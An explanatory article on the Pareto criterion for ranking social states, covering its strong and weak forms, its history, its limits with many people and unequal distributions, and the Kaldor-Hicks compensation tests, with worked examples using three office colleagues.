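# Pareto criteria for ranking social states by preference satisfaction

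## Social states, preferences and the Pareto rule

The Pareto criterion is a rule for comparing overall states of a society using only its members' preferences. One state is better than another if it satisfies somebody's preferences more and nobody's less. Economists use the rule to assess markets and policies, and philosophers use it in arguments about what makes one outcome better than another. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist.

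Suppose three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Carla, share an office. Ana has the desk by the window and dislikes the glare. Ben sits in a dark corner and would like some daylight. Carla doesn't mind who sits where. Let y be the present arrangement and x the arrangement after Ana and Ben swap desks. Ana and Ben both prefer x and Carla is indifferent, so x is Pareto-superior to y.

If Carla instead prefers to keep Ana beside her, x is not superior to y, because Carla does worse in x, and y is not superior to x, because Ana and Ben do worse in y. The Pareto rule therefore leaves the two states unranked, as it does most pairs of real policies. This is different from judging them equally good.

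In symbols, let u_i(x) be a number that represents how high state x stands in the preferences of person i. Then x is Pareto-superior to y if

u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y) for every person i, and u_i(x) > u_i(y) for at least one person i.

A state is Pareto-optimal if no available state is Pareto-superior to it. Whether a state is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on which alternatives are available. In the first version of the story, y is not Pareto-optimal because the colleagues could swap. If Ben's computer were bolted to the wall and no other change were possible, y would be Pareto-optimal despite the glare.

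### States, preferences and utility numbers

A social state is a complete description of how things are for everyone in a society, and is one of the options being ranked. "Ana and Ben swap desks" is only a label for such a description. If the swap also brings Ben's loud phone calls closer to Carla, the calls are part of that state, and Carla's attitude to it must take them into account.

A preference compares alternatives. Ana may want both daylight and quiet, but if she prefers daylight, she would take it when she could have only one. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, a paper on how to compare the well-being of different people, describes a preference over outcomes as a psychological state that relates its holder to those outcomes. Preference satisfaction is the extent to which a state is as a person wants it to be, whether or not the person feels content. If a man wants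 his daughter to do well abroad and she does, his preference is satisfied even if he never hears about it.

*Lessons from economics* points out that economists use "utility" in two senses. When they write social welfare as a function of everyone's utilities, a person's utility means her well-being, or what is good for her. In the theory of choice, it means the value of a function that represents her preferences. The two coincide only if a person is always better off when she gets more of what she prefers. Here, utility has the second meaning, a number that represents how high a state ranks in a person's preferences.

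A measure of preference satisfaction can be ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal measure gives only the order of the states. If Ana prefers x to y and y to z, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2, 1, because the sizes of the gaps have no meaning. In a cardinal measure, the relative sizes of the gaps also have meaning. One way to construct such a measure is to ask Ana about gambles. If she is indifferent between y for certain and a coin toss between x and z, the number for y must be halfway between the numbers for x and z. Her numbers could then be 3, 2, 1 or 30, 20, 10, but not 100, 2, 1. In general, replacing a cardinal measure u with a·u + b, where a is positive, loses no information.

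Even a cardinal measure for each person doesn't determine how Ana's numbers relate to Ben's. That requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain, loss or level of welfare is larger than another's. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* questions the basis for such judgements. Theorists who rank outcomes with a social welfare function take u_i(x) > u_j(y) to indicate that person i is better off in x than person j is in y. But if well-being depends only on each person's preferences over outcomes, it isn't obvious what would make that statement true, because each person's preferences order states only for that person.

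Observing people's behaviour doesn't obviously let us compare the strength of their preferences. Bai (2019), in *Scientific Resource Allocation and Utilitarianism*, suggests that of two people who can buy a ticket to a match, the one willing to pay more reveals the stronger preference. That inference works only if money matters equally to both. A rich person with a mild interest can outbid a poor one who has followed the team for decades. To correct for this, we would have to know how much an extra euro matters to each of them, which is another interpersonal comparison.

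The Pareto rule depends only on how each person ranks the social states. We can rescale each person's utility numbers in a different way, and as long as higher numbers stay higher, the rule gives the same results because every inequality in its definition still holds. Rescaling can, however, change which state has the larger sum of utilities. Suppose a move from one state to another raises Ana's utility from 1 to 3 and lowers Ben's from 4 to 3. The total rises from 5 to 6. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, which doesn't change his preferences, the total falls from 41 to 33.

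### Three Pareto principles

Several principles go by Pareto's name, and they differ in how much agreement they require.

- **Strong Pareto principle:** if nobody prefers y to x and somebody prefers x to y, then x is socially better.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everybody strictly prefers x to y, then x is socially better.
- **Pareto indifference:** if everybody is indifferent between x and y, then x and y are socially equally good.

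"Strictly" rules out indifference. With only Ana and Ben in the society, the principles come apart as follows.

| Ana | Ben | Weak principle | Strong principle | Pareto indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prefers x | prefers x | x is better | x is better | no verdict |
| indifferent | prefers x | no verdict | x is better | no verdict |
| indifferent | indifferent | no verdict | no verdict | equally good |
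| prefers x | prefers y | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

The criterion at the start of this section is the strong Pareto criterion, but writers often mean the weak one. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), an article on the economic analysis of law, gives the weak version as the principle economists normally assume: if each individual prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the first.

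The strong principle implies the weak one, because if everybody prefers x to y, then somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y. The weak principle does not imply the strong one. A society that ranks states by Ana's preferences alone, ignoring Ben's completely, satisfies the weak principle because Ana prefers whatever everybody prefers. But it violates the strong principle in the second row of the table, where Ben prefers x and Ana is indifferent, because it treats x and y as equally good.

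The strong principle does not imply Pareto indifference. A society could follow Ana's preferences, use Ben's to break her ties, and, when both are indifferent, favour the state with more oak trees. That ranking satisfies the strong principle but violates Pareto indifference. The usual argument against counting the oak trees is that how well a society fares depends only on how its members fare, so a difference that matters to none of them can't make the society better off. Someone who thinks forests have value even if nobody cares about them will reject this argument, but can still accept the strong principle.

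### Where the rule came from

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that one could, in principle, add up across people. Pareto wanted to judge economic change without adding up utilities. In his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) he worked from the combinations of goods that a person would choose or be indifferent between, and he held that the satisfactions of different people are not quantities of the same kind. We can still call a change an improvement, without summing satisfactions, if it moves everyone to a position they prefer.

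In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins gave other economists a stronger reason to take up this approach. He objected to a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Robbins replied that no observation can test this claim, because we can see what each person chooses but cannot measure one person's satisfaction against another's. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but thought that they rest on a value judgement, which economics as a science can't supply.

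The Pareto rule does without that particular value judgement. It makes another, that the satisfaction of people's preferences is what counts in favour of a state. This is easy to miss. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* describes people, many of whom may never have heard of Pareto, who treat the principle as a moral mandate for some policy or transaction, a mandate somehow grounded in the science of economics. Robbins's doubts give no support to that reading. At most they show that the rule avoids one contested assumption. (The same paper also separates the efficiency principle from Pareto's "80-20 rule", the observation that a small share of causes often produces most of an effect. The two have little in common besides the name.)

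### Why preference utilitarians accept the rule

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best state is the one with the greatest total satisfaction of preferences. It does need comparisons between people, because it adds their gains and losses together. It also implies the strong Pareto principle, and the proof takes one line. The difference between the totals in x and y is

Σ u_i(x) − Σ u_i(y) = Σ [u_i(x) − u_i(y)].

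If x is Pareto-superior to y, no term on the right is negative and at least one is positive, so the total is higher in x. (This assumes that the same finite group of people exists in both states.)

The result doesn't depend on how one converts Ana's units into Ben's, because the sum stays positive when each person's term is multiplied by any positive weight. So even a utilitarian who has no idea how to compare the two of them can be certain that the desk swap raises the total, as long as Carla really doesn't mind. That uncertainty matters only when a change makes somebody worse off.

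Many views that reject the utilitarian total also satisfy the strong principle. For example, someone who wants to give extra weight to people who are badly off might add up the square roots of utilities on a common scale. If Ana is at 9 and Ben at 0 in one state, and both are at 4 in another, the first state has the higher total (9 to 8), but the second has the higher sum of square roots (4 to 3). Both methods still rank every Pareto-superior state higher, because a square root rises whenever the number under it does. Someone else might accept the rule on the ground that nobody has reason to complain about a change that leaves them no worse off, and might think that no further ranking is possible.

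Preference utilitarianism follows from the rule only if we also assume that different people's gains and losses are comparable and that only their sum matters. Both assumptions are controversial, and the desk swap is not evidence for either. Utilitarians who count pleasure instead of preference satisfaction will reject the preference form of the rule in cases where people prefer something that brings them less pleasure.

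### Kitcher on the collective good

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher has worked out in some detail how one might start from preferences without adding them up. In "Organizing Inquiry", the ninth chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he asks what collective good scientific research should promote and how that good relates to the wishes of a society's members. Neither this chapter nor the next, "Well-Ordered Science", states or evaluates the Pareto rule, but Kitcher does explain what he finds hard about any move from individual good to collective good.

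One answer Kitcher considers is objectivism, on which some ends are worth pursuing whatever people prefer. His example is a position that adds up everyone's welfare and then discounts the total where inequality is pronounced. He declines to develop it, partly because he doubts that we can separate what is good for a person from that person's own reflective preferences, and partly because he finds aggregating individual welfare extremely difficult. He proposes "something more modest", which bases each person's good on personal preferences and uses democratic ideals, which he takes for granted, to link that to the good of all.

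In the next chapter, Kitcher rejects simply following majority vote, since people's preferences often come from impulse or ignorance. He instead imagines a procedure in which representative citizens learn what each line of research might achieve and revise their preferences accordingly, into "tutored" ones. They then explain to one another what they prefer and how strongly, and revise again in light of what others need. Finally, each citizen lists the outcomes that research should aim at and assigns each outcome a value. If the lists are identical, that list expresses the collective preference. If they differ, the citizens look for a list that all of them can accept as fair, and they vote if several qualify. If none does, they vote on all the lists that anyone considers fair.

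The first branch resembles the weak Pareto principle in that unanimity settles the matter, but Kitcher's citizens have to agree on a whole schedule of values rather than on one pair of states. Where they disagree, his procedure still produces an answer through fairness and voting. The treatment of harm also differs. Kitcher writes that research bringing large benefits to one part of society while harming others will not measure up to the standard. A utilitarian would want to know the size of the benefits and harms, and the Pareto rule would leave the matter open.

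For this reason Bai's reading of Kitcher as a utilitarian seems to me-too strong a label for the book.

 

Bai holds that Kitcher puts collective welfare ahead of individual rights. But Kitcher's procedure first rules out research methods that would violate anyone's rights, as the citizens understand those rights. An impartial arbitrator then picks the research programme with the highest expected utility. This step looks utilitarian, but the utilities come from the list that the citizens have settled on together, not from a sum of their separate satisfactions.

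Other critics doubt the turn to deliberation itself. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher relies on an imaginary democratic procedure because he has no solution to the problem of aggregating interests, and that a shared commitment to democracy doesn't show that such a procedure should set the goals of science. Keren adds that we are not very good at predicting what an ideal procedure would choose. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, likewise argues that the ideal fails to guide action. The Pareto rule is easier to apply in this respect, at least when it takes people's preferences as they are, but those preferences then reflect the ignorance that Kitcher wanted to remove.

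Kitcher (2000) comes closest to the Pareto rule in *Parfit's Puzzle*, an article about population size that adopts a "same number quality principle". If two worlds have the same number of people in each group, the second is better when the quality of life is at least as high for every group and higher for at least one. This principle has the form of the strong Pareto principle, with quality of life in place of preference satisfaction. Kitcher makes the replacement deliberately, because the comparison includes the lives of future generations, which the preferences of existing people can't measure.

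Kitcher's principle also differs from the Pareto rule because he describes worlds by how many people live at each level of quality, without recording who they are. Suppose Ana's life has quality 80 and Ben's 60 in one world, while in another Ana's has 65 and Ben's 85. Listed from highest to lowest, the first world is (80, 60) and the second is (85, 65), so Kitcher's principle ranks the second higher. This ranking relies on his assumption that the quality of different people's lives is fully comparable. The Pareto rule doesn't need that assumption, because it considers each person's preference between the two worlds separately. Ana's quality of life is 15 points lower in the second world, so if her preferences follow the quality of her life, the rule leaves the two worlds unranked.

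## What the rule ranks and what it leaves unranked

Four states involving the same three colleagues show what the Pareto rule ranks and what it leaves unranked. The numbers are ordinal utilities, so a higher number in Ana's column means only that she prefers that state.

| State | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |

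B is superior to A, because Ana prefers it and the other two are indifferent. A and B are both superior to D, which everybody ranks lower. C is also superior to D, because Ana and Ben prefer it and Carla is indifferent. The rule leaves the other two of the six pairs unranked, because Ana and Ben prefer C to both A and B, while Carla prefers both A and B to C.

These results rely on the strong principle. The weak principle ranks only two pairs, A over D and B over D, because somebody is indifferent in each of the other two pairs.

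### A partial ordering

The economist Amartya Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, calls the general pattern behind these comparisons the "dominance partial ordering". Given a list of things that matter, x is better than y if it has more of one of them and no less of any other. Someone choosing a flat might compare size, daylight and quiet this way. The Pareto rule applies the same reasoning to a list of people's utilities. According to Sen, critics of the Pareto principle, himself included, accept dominance reasoning but object to the list, because they think features of a state other than utilities may matter in their own right.

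A partial ordering must be consistent, and the Pareto relation is. It never runs both ways: if x is superior to y, somebody is worse off in y, so y can't be superior to x. It is also transitive. If x is superior to y and y to z, then for every person i

u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y) ≥ u_i(z),

and anyone who gains in one of the two steps also gains overall. So once we know that B is superior to A and A to D, we don't need to check B against D.

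The ordering is partial because of C. If these four states are the only ones available, B and C are both Pareto-optimal, since nothing in the table is superior to either. A is not optimal, because B is superior to it, but this does not imply that C is better than A. An official told to replace A with some Pareto-optimal state could choose C and make Carla worse off.

The word "optimal" encourages this mistake because it ordinarily means "best", while the meaning of "Pareto optimal" is closer to "not wasteful". The title of Crooked Timber's *The most misleading definition in economics* (2015), a draft excerpt from a book on economics, refers to Pareto optimality.

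### Why unranked states need not be equally good

"Unranked" can't mean "equally good". B is superior to A, and C is unranked against both. If every unranked pair were equally good, C would be exactly as good as A and exactly as good as B, so A and B would be equally good, which contradicts B's superiority to A.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If A and C were equally good, even a slight improvement to A should produce a state better than C. B is A with a small gain for Ana, yet B and C are still unranked.

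A more cautious version treats only the Pareto-optimal states as equals. According to Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions*, economists who rule out all comparisons between people regard all states in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing as "equally good". In the table, this gives a consistent ranking, with B and C tied at the top, A below them and D last. But if B becomes unavailable, A and C are the optimal states and must be equally good, although C was better than A while B was possible. Neither A nor C has changed, and nobody feels differently about them, so the view can't be right if "better" is supposed to describe the two states themselves.

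Boadway and Bruce (1984) write that orderings based on the Pareto principle alone are incomplete, but that the principle itself isn't the problem. One can therefore keep the principle and add to it, for example with a test of whether the winners could compensate the losers, or a rule that compares different people's gains.

### "Better if" and "better only if"

Whether the rule leaves room for such an addition depends on how we read it. Sen explains in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), that the Pareto comparison "only asserts" that a state is definitely better if everyone's utility is higher in it. (A footnote gives the version in which one person gains and nobody loses.) On this reading, Pareto superiority is sufficient for a state to be socially better. The rule leaves open whether C is better than A, so someone with another reason to rank them can do so without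 contradicting it.

The stricter reading also makes Pareto superiority a necessary condition, so x is socially better than y only if x is Pareto-superior to y. Moving between A and C is then not an improvement in either direction. This is a much stronger claim, because it turns the absence of a ranking into a judgement about the change. It would need an argument that no gain to one person, however large, can make up for any loss to another, and the principles in the first section don't provide one.

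The two readings are easy to confuse partly because of how economists came to use the rule. *Pareto's Revenge* (Kanbur 2005) traces the word "only" to the school around Robbins, which held that economists, speaking as economists, could call a change an improvement only if nobody lost by it. That restricts what economists may assert, but it leaves open whether changes that make someone worse off can be improvements.

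In practice, the stricter reading favours the state a society starts from. Officials who make only those changes that count as improvements would move from A to B and stay there. If they started from C, they would stay in C, although Carla prefers both A and B. Kanbur recalls his outrage, as a young economist, that the rule doesn't allow us to call society better off when a dollar is taken from a billionaire and given to a pauper. It doesn't allow us to say so after the opposite transfer either. The rule therefore doesn't favour billionaires as such, but officials who follow the stricter reading would make neither transfer, which leaves the existing inequality in place.

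Kanbur later moved partway back toward the Pareto criterion. He imagines two equally poor people and a reform that gives one of them 100 and costs the other 30, for a net gain of 70. At a cost of 10, the government could redesign the reform so that each gains 30, for a net gain of 60. Kanbur prefers the redesigned reform because he is unwilling to let one poor person's gain cancel another's loss, and because losers tend to resist reforms and may block them. Both reasons have some force, but neither commits him to the "only if" reading. He doesn't adopt it, since he would still support transfers from rich to poor that the rich were unable to block.

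### Why the rule needs no comparison between people

In *Well-Being and Equity*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler calls the pairing of a person with an outcome a "life-history". Being Carla in A is one life-history, and being Carla in C is another. The Pareto principles require only that we rank life-histories belonging to the same person, so applying them to the table means comparing numbers within a column and never across a row.

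We can therefore change the numbers in each column separately, as long as we keep their order. Replace Ana's 4, 5, 6 and 9 with 1, 2, 3 and 4. Replace Ben's 4, 5 and 9 with −100, 0 and 1, and Carla's 4 and 5 with 0 and 1,000. The states become

A = (2, 0, 1000), B = (3, 0, 1000), C = (4, 1, 0), D = (1, −100, 0).

Each person orders the states as before, so B is still superior to A, D is still inferior to the other three, and C is still unranked against A and B.

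The change alters the order of the totals and also removes the apparent equality of A, which now looks like a society with one very fortunate member. Calling a state equal requires comparing one column with another, and ordinal numbers don't support that comparison.

The Pareto rule avoids comparing different people's utilities by ranking one state above another only when that ranking would hold however we made the comparison. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call this a "unanimity" ordering. If all we know about social welfare is that it rises when anyone's utility rises, the Pareto ranking contains the judgements on which all welfare measures with this property agree.

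Going back to the original numbers, suppose that we add up utilities but multiply Carla's by a weight w. The totals are

- A: 10 + 5w
- B: 11 + 5w
- C: 18 + 4w
- D: 8 + 4w

For every positive w, B ranks above A, and D ranks last. C ranks first if w is below 7, between B and A if w is between 7 and 8, and below both if w is above 8. These are the only three complete rankings without ties that agree with the Pareto rule, and choosing among them means deciding how much Carla's loss counts against the gains of the other two.

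### How quickly agreement runs out

Three people already leave two of the six pairs unranked, and adding people makes matters worse. Take two states, x and y, and suppose that each of n people is equally likely to prefer either, independently of the others, with nobody indifferent. All n prefer x with probability (1/2)^n, and all n prefer y with the same probability. The chance that one state is superior to the other is therefore

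2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n).

| People | Chance that the rule ranks the pair |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 |
| 10 | about 0.2% |
| 20 | about 2 in a million |

The rule ranks four of the six pairs in the four-state table. For three people with independent preferences, it would rank only 1.5 of the six on average.

Engineers meet the same problem when they judge a design by several objectives, such as cost, weight and safety. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) derive the same formula, with objectives in place of people. They also counted the Pareto-optimal options in artificial test problems with 1,024 options each. Fewer than 5% of the options were optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99% with twenty. Telling someone to pick a Pareto-optimal option therefore hardly narrows the choice when there are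 twenty objectives.

It is also possible to calculate how many options will be optimal on average. *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (2016), which looks at finding a group's optimal outcomes by starting from subgroups, reports a formula from earlier work for the case in which all combinations of preferences are equally likely. For four options and n people, the expected number is

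4 − 6/2^(n−1) + 4/3^(n−1) − 1/4^(n−1).

For three people this comes to about 2.9 of the four options, and for ten people to 3.99.

A larger set of options helps up to a point, because each option then has more rivals that might be superior to it. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) studies options whose values on each dimension are random and independent. If each dimension represents a person, a standard approximation cited in the paper implies that only about a hundred of a million options are optimal for a group of three. The rule can therefore be very useful to a small group with many options.

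If people rank the options independently and at random, the Pareto rule almost certainly ranks no option above another once the number of people is clearly above 2·log₂(m), where m is the number of options. For a million options, the threshold is about 40 people. A million options form about 500 billion pairs, and with 40 people the chance that the rule ranks any given pair is 2^(−39), or about 1 in 550 billion, so we should expect about one ranked pair in the whole collection. With 50 people, we should expect about one ranked pair in every thousand such collections.

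Real people's preferences are not independent of each other. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation makes it more likely that one option is superior to another, and negative correlation makes it less likely. If two people are dividing a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share, their preferences are exactly opposed, and the rule never ranks one division above another. If people have identical preferences, the rule can always rank the options.

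Most cases lie in between, and the size of the group still matters a great deal. Suppose each person independently prefers one state with probability 0.9. The chance of unanimity is then about 35% with ten people, compared with 0.2% if their preferences were coin tosses. With twenty people it is 12%, and with a hundred it is about 3 in 100,000. Broad agreement isn't enough to rank two states in a large society, because one person with the opposite preference leaves them unranked. For example, nearly everyone would prefer cleaner tap water, but someone who sells bottled water may prefer the water as it is.

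Under the strong Pareto principle, people who are indifferent between two states don't affect how those states are ranked. Everyone who does have a preference must agree, however large the majority on one side. If Ana and Ben swap desks in a city of a million and nobody else minds, only their two preferences count. This is one reason the rule suits private exchanges better than national policies, which tend to affect almost everyone a little.

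The calculation also assumes that the two states are chosen at random, whereas people look for changes that suit everybody involved. Pareto-superior proposals should therefore be more common than the formula implies, at least until people have carried out the obvious ones. In public policy, though, such proposals still seem to be rare. Kanbur writes that almost every policy intervention leaves somebody worse off, and that economists who stuck to the rule could say nothing about society's well-being in any realistic policy setting.

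### How an optimal state can be very unequal

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla have 100 loaves to divide, and that each cares only about getting more loaves. Any division that uses all 100 is Pareto-optimal, because an extra loaf for one person has to come from another. There are 5,151 such divisions in whole loaves, including one that gives 34 to Ana and 33 to each of the others, and one that gives all 100 to Ana. Switching from any of these divisions to another gives someone fewer loaves, so the rule leaves every pair unranked.

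If we also count the divisions that waste some bread, there are 176,851 possibilities, and Pareto optimality excludes about 97% of them. It excludes them because they waste bread, however fairly they distribute the rest. Giving each person 30 loaves and throwing away 10 isn't optimal, while giving Ana all 100 is. But giving Ana everything isn't superior to the equal division, since Ben and Carla would each lose 30 loaves. C and A are related in the same way, though less extremely.

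Sen gives the example of a society in which some people live in luxury while others starve. If feeding the starving requires taking something from the rich, and the rich would rather keep it, then no available state is Pareto-superior to this one. Kanbur recalls Sen telling a seminar that a Pareto-optimal society can still be "perfectly disgusting".

Preferences between social states can include concern for others. If Ana would rather see Ben eat than keep her hundredth loaf, they both prefer that she give it to him, and as long as Carla doesn't object, the state in which Ana has everything is not Pareto-optimal. Extreme inequality is Pareto-optimal only if every change that would reduce it is one that somebody, rich or not, objects to.

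The nearly equal division of the loaves is just as optimal as the one that gives Ana everything, so the rule doesn't favour inequality either. Sen writes that the criterion doesn't take distribution into account, and that we can't address distributional issues without considering conflicts of interest. Anyone who thinks 34, 33 and 33 is a better division than 100, 0 and 0 needs a further view about how Ana's loss of 66 loaves compares with a gain of 33 each for Ben and Carla.

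## Changes with winners and losers: the compensation tests

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Bread became cheaper and landowners lost income. The Pareto rule leaves the two states unranked, because the landowners preferred the tariffs. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod used the case against Robbins. Harrod argued that if economists may not weigh one person's gain against another's loss, they can't recommend the repeal or any other policy that hurts somebody. "The economist as an advisor is completely stultified", he wrote, as quoted in HET Website's *The Paretian System*.

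Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need to make the comparison. They could show that the repeal produced enough to compensate every landowner in full and still leave everybody else better off. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes Kaldor's view that whether the landowners should actually get the money is a political question, on which economists, as economists, can hardly give an opinion.

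John Hicks took the same position later that year in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). He thought compensation offered a way to judge reforms without adding up different people's satisfactions or relying on the economist's own idea of what is good for society.

### The two tests

Suppose a new road would save Ana a long drive, and she would pay up to 100 euros for it. It would also bring traffic past Ben's house, and he would need 60 euros to make up for the noise. If the town builds the road, Ana could pay Ben 70 euros and both would be better off than before. Ben could instead offer Ana money to give up the road, but he would offer at most 60 euros and she would want at least 100. The road therefore passes both of the following tests.

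- **Kaldor's test:** a move from x to y passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still gain. In other words, some redistribution of y is Pareto-superior to x.
- **Hicks's test:** a move from x to y passes if the losers could not profitably bribe the winners to forgo it. In other words, no redistribution of x is Pareto-superior to y.

"Redistribution" here means moving goods or money from one person to another at no cost. Each person compares only her own positions in the different states, so neither test requires judging whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss in any sense other than money.

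The test in Hicks's 1939 article works in the same direction as Kaldor's. It counts a reform as an improvement if the reform allows compensation and still shows a net advantage. The bribe test isn't in that article. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) traces it to an article Hicks published in 1940.

By these definitions, a move passes Hicks's test exactly when the reverse move fails Kaldor's. If Ana goes from 34 of the previous section's 100 loaves to all 100, she can compensate Ben and Carla only by giving back everything she gained, so the move fails Kaldor's test. The reverse move also fails it, because Ben and Carla would have to return all the loaves they gained. Both moves therefore pass Hicks's test, so neither test helps anyone decide how to divide a fixed amount of bread.

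### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that two states can each pass Kaldor's test against the other. Just and colleagues discuss a simple example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, given here with Ana and Ben as the two people. Both would rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either. The numbers in the last column are ordinal utilities, with Ana's first.

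| State | Ana has | Ben has | Utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2 wheat | 1 cotton | (4, 2) |
| X, if Ana gives Ben 1 wheat | 1 wheat | 1 wheat, 1 cotton | (1, 5) |
| Y | 1 wheat | 2 cotton | (1, 4) |
| Y, if Ben gives Ana 1 cotton | 1 wheat, 1 cotton | 1 cotton | (5, 2) |

In a move from X to Y, Ben wins and Ana loses. But in Y Ben could give Ana a unit of cotton, which leads to (5, 2). Ana is then better off than in X and Ben is no worse off, so the move passes Kaldor's test. In a move from Y back to X, Ana wins and Ben loses. But in X Ana could give Ben a unit of wheat, which leads to (1, 5). Ben is then better off than in Y and Ana is no worse off, so this move passes as well.

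In each case, the winner only breaks even after paying, which is enough for Pareto superiority. If the units are divisible, the winner can pay slightly less and also end up better off, as the wording of Kaldor's test requires.

The reversal happens because the two states contain different goods. Ana has no cotton, so one unit of it more than makes up for the wheat she loses in the move to Y. Ben has no wheat, so one unit of it more than makes up for the cotton he loses in the move back. Scitovsky called the result absurd, which seems right, since a test for improvement shouldn't count both a change and its reversal as improvements.

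Just and colleagues think the problem rarely matters in practice. They argue that if what a society can produce stays fixed, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people want less of as they get richer. This seems too strong, because their proof measures every payment in the same good, whereas Ben pays in cotton and Ana in wheat. Suppose each of them values a bundle at the square root of its wheat plus the square root of its cotton. They then want more of both goods as they get richer. Yet X is now (1.41, 1) and Y is (1, 1.41), while redistribution leads from X to (1, 2) and from Y to (2, 1), so the reversal still occurs.

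They have a better point about which options are compared. If an acre yields one unit of either crop, Ana could replace half her wheat with cotton and turn X into (5, 2) without taking anything from Ben. Someone who could choose from every possible plan would pick neither X nor Y. But governments often have to compare two imperfect proposals, and Just and colleagues accept that reversals can matter where a market failure rules out the better plans.

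### The double test and its problems

Scitovsky proposed requiring that a move pass Kaldor's test and that the reverse move fail it, which is equivalent to passing both Kaldor's and Hicks's tests. This requirement leaves X and Y unranked and so removes the contradiction.

Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the double test still allows another inconsistency, because it isn't transitive. As an example, we can add a third state, Z = (5, 1), from which a redistribution can reach (4, 3), and assume that this and the redistributions already given are the only ones possible.

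- Y passes the double test against Z, because (5, 2) is superior to (5, 1) and nothing reachable from Z is superior to Y.
- Z passes against X, because (4, 3) is superior to (4, 2) and nothing reachable from X is superior to Z.
- Y does not pass against X, as before.

An official could therefore justify going from X to Z and then from Z to Y, but not from X to Y directly.

Paul Samuelson raised a different objection in 1950. The double test compares x and y under the actual distribution of goods in each, so redistributing the goods can change the result. Y fails the double test against X, but if Ben gives Ana the cotton, the society moves to (5, 2), which passes even though it contains exactly the same goods as Y. Samuelson wanted y to count as better than x only if, for every distribution possible in x, some distribution possible in y is superior. This removes both inconsistencies, but it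 is so demanding that it often leaves ordinary policies unranked, such as those that produce more of one good and less of another.

### Compensation paid and compensation merely possible

These repairs make the test more consistent without changing what the losers receive. If Ana pays Ben 70 euros for the road, she is 30 ahead and he is 10 ahead, so the road with the payment is Pareto-superior to no road. If she pays nothing, she is 100 ahead and he is 60 behind. The road passes Kaldor's test in both cases, even though Ben is worse off in the second. Economists call a change that passes the test a "potential Pareto improvement", which can make it sound closer to a Pareto improvement than it is.

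Ian Little made the ethical objection in 1950. As HET Website quotes him, he doubted that many people would accept that a change "necessarily" increases a community's wealth when it makes the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could overcompensate the poor but won't. Kaldor could reply that he was only identifying what is economically possible and leaving the rest to politics. That describes his test fairly, but it means that a change that passes the test can't be called an improvement without a further judgement about the losers.

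Payment also prevents the reversal. If Ben actually gives Ana the cotton, the society is at (5, 2). No redistribution of X shown in the table is superior to (5, 2), so Kaldor's test no longer supports going back.

One reason not to always compensate losers is the expense. Officials have to find the losers, estimate their losses and raise the money, and the taxes may reduce production. Hicks wanted economists to assess a reform and its compensation together, and expected that they would then have to reject many reforms with small gains. He was uneasy about going without compensation, writing that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". But he didn't hold that losers should always be paid, because he regarded that as a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict.

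Even after a decision to pay compensation, the amount remains to be settled. Any payment between 60 and 100 euros leaves both Ana and Ben better off, but they prefer different amounts. Kenneth Arrow made this point about tax reform in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Abolishing a tax on one commodity, with suitable adjustments to other taxes and incomes, might benefit everybody, but there are many such adjustments, and a society needs some way to choose among them before it can act.

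### Why willingness to pay favours the rich

Nobody can negotiate payments among millions of people, so analysts estimate them. They add up what the winners would pay for a change and subtract what the losers would need in order to accept it. If the result is positive, they conclude that the winners could compensate the losers.

Like the bids for the match ticket in the first section, these amounts depend on how much money people have. If an extra euro raises person i's utility by λ_i, a small change that raises her utility by Δu_i is worth roughly

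Δu_i / λ_i euros

to her. An extra euro usually matters less to a person as she gets richer, so λ_i falls and the same improvement is worth more euros. Suppose an airport can send its night flights over Ana's house or over Ben's. Ana is rich and would pay 1,000 euros for quiet nights, while Ben is poor and would pay 200. By this measure the flights should go over Ben. If the two swapped incomes, the amounts would probably swap as well, and the flights would go over Ana.

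A defender of the test might say that Ana could pay Ben 500 euros to put up with the noise, and that he might be glad to accept. This is a good answer if she actually pays him, but otherwise he gets the noise because he is poor. Asking Ben what he would accept to put up with the noise, rather than what he would pay to prevent it, may raise his figure, since his income doesn't cap it. But that question assumes he already has a right to quiet nights, and Ana could claim a right to make noise.

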